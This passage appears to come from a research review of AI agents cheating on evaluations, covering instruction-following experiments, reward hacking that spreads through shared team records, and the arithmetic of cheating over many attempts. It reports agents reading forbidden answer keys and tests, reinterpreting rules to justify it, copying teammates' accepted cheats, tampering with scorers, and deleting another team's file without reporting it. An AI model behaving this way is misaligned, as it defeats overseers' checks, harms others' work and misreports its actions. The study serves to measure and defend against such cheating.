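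Newer models are more likely to obey a rule, especially one that specifies exactly what they mustn't touch. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put a folder called `admin/` in the agent's workspace for each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The folder contained the reference solution and the tests, with a note explaining what they were for. File watchers recorded every time an agent opened one of these files, so the researchers didn't need a judge.

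| Share of runs in which the agent opened the files | No instruction | Avoid any "hacking vulnerability" | Avoid an "information leak" | Don't access solution or test files | Don't read `admin/` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
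| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The vaguest warning roughly halved the rate for four of the five models, and naming the files cut it to nearly zero. For Gemini, neither general warning had an effect, but the specific ones mostly worked.

Roth and colleagues regard the vaguest warning as the most realistic, because a designer usually doesn't know what flaws an environment has. But a designer who deliberately leaves the answer key readable does know what to forbid, so the last two columns are a better guide to that case. These columns also contain the strongest evidence that instructions could replace concealment.

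Even a specific rule can be open to interpretation. After running the solution and test scripts in `admin/`, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction only forbade reading them. Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution despite a warning from Roth and colleagues about an information leak, on the grounds that the solution's method was different from its answer.

Rules are weaker still when the shortcut is a pattern in data the agent needs to use. In BAITBENCH, warnings about leakage and duplicates made little difference. It is harder for an agent to judge whether a model has learned a shortcut than to recognise that it is opening a forbidden folder.

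### What a clear rule does well

Some of what researchers call cheating may be a misunderstanding. Given no instruction about the tests for one task, Claude Opus 5 read them, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. The note in the folder didn't forbid reading them either, and one sentence beforehand would have made clear whether it was allowed.

Dreadnode's first prompt had the same problem, because the researchers gave agents a web search tool and no limits on its use. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. By that standard, some searches under the first prompt were cheating only on certain readings of the task. The fall from 33.0% to 8.5% therefore partly reflects agents learning what the researchers wanted.

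A rule can also be more selective than a block on web access. Kouremetis and colleagues let agents look up general techniques and documentation but not the solution to the challenge, whereas an agent with no web access can't look up any of these. An instruction takes almost no effort to add, and in this study it didn't reduce the number of challenges that agents solved honestly. In the Quran-recitation experiment, a one-paragraph announcement of a held-out set may have helped stop Codex from memorising answers.

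### How much depends on the model

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of 20 models, at 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

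These rates are averages over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan describes as "ordinary tasks". Faisal says cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

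Tampering with the scorer is a familiar risk in research, but deleting another team's file is very different from raising a score over hundreds of attempts. The tracker may also be poor at predicting whether a model will obey an explicit ban. Faisal quotes Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, as wanting reasonable alignment "by default", which suggests that the scenarios measure how agents behave without special warnings.

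Models may rank differently on different benchmarks. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five models on two older benchmarks. All four cheated on 78 to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, but on at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on Roth and colleagues' own benchmark and least often on ImpossibleBench.

Results for one version of a model also may not hold for the next. On the tracker, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The second figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

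### When agents read each other's records

An agent that obeys a rule when it works alone may break it after seeing a teammate do so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Most of the experiments used ImpossibleBench problems with one faulty test. Every agent had instructions not to change the tests or write special cases for them, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

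Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each member's latest code, marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% has more than one cause. Teams were told in their instructions that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. In a separate experiment, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told the same thing. To isolate the effect of seeing a cheat, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from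 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked better before a cheat had been accepted. When the teammate warned the others about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

This is a serious problem for research systems that share results, because they usually rank attempts by score. A successful cheat would be listed as the best result so far, which is at least as strong an endorsement as "accepted". Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that reward hacks can survive the step that combines candidates, and that a system can start sending more work to the agents that cheat.

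Honest failures in the record can also encourage cheating, and a research agent's records are mostly failures. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

Some models seem much less susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. For *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either. This may not hold for every Claude model, since Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

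Vaid's rates are probably higher than a research team would see, because the agents had no honest way to pass. The experiments are still a good reason to control what goes into a shared record. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A controller outside the agents' reach could go further and share only work that has passed, but nobody has tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading.

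It may also help to give each new task to a fresh agent. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had never seen a cheat.

### Two hundred attempts

Suppose an agent obeys its instructions 99% of the time. On a benchmark where it tries each task once, the other 1% can add at most about one point to its score. But a research agent may make hundreds of attempts and keep the one that scores highest. If cheating scores higher than honest work, as copying answers usually does, a single cheating attempt is enough to decide the result.

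If an agent cheats with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one cheat in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 200$, this is $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$.

| Cheating rate per attempt | Chance of at least one cheat in 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| 8.5% (Dreadnode's severe prompt) | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 87% |
| 0.8% (the best model on Gray Swan's tracker) | 80% |
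| 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 2% |

Counting only successful cheating doesn't reduce the risk much. Under Dreadnode's severe prompt, agents both cheated and passed in 11 of 506 runs, or 2.2%. At that rate, the chance of at least one successful cheat in 200 runs is still about 99%.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can make the risk smaller or larger. If an agent cheats on every attempt in one search out of a hundred and never in the rest, the average rate is 1% per attempt, and only 1% of searches go wrong however many attempts each one makes. But an agent may also become more likely to cheat after repeated failures. Roth and colleagues found more cheating on harder tasks, and GPT-5 cheated in the ImpossibleBench run only after its honest solution had failed five times.

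An agent could cheat on no more than about one attempt in 3,900 if the chance of any cheating in 200 independent attempts is to stay below 5%. None of these studies comes close to showing that a model is this reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the `admin/` folder in 88 runs when the instructions forbade it, but a model that opens the folder 3.4% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of never opening it in 88 runs. At that rate, a search of 200 attempts would almost certainly include at least one cheat.

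A designer would need about 11,700 runs with no cheating to be 95% confident that the rate was low enough. Roth and colleagues spent about $2,500 on 2,225 runs, so at their prices this would cost around $13,000, and research tasks would usually cost more because they take longer. The designer would have to repeat the test for each new model, and probably for each new kind of task. Moving the answer key to another container is much cheaper.

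A lower rate of obedience is acceptable if something else catches the cheats. An agent that obeys 99.5% of the time would meet the same 5% limit if an outside check removed 95% of its cheats before the search ranked the candidates. A hidden held-out test also reduces the harm from cheats that get through, because copying answers to the development questions won't raise the held-out score. The search might still be wasted, as it was when it kept Codex's lookup table instead of a working compiler, but the held-out score would show that the result was worthless.
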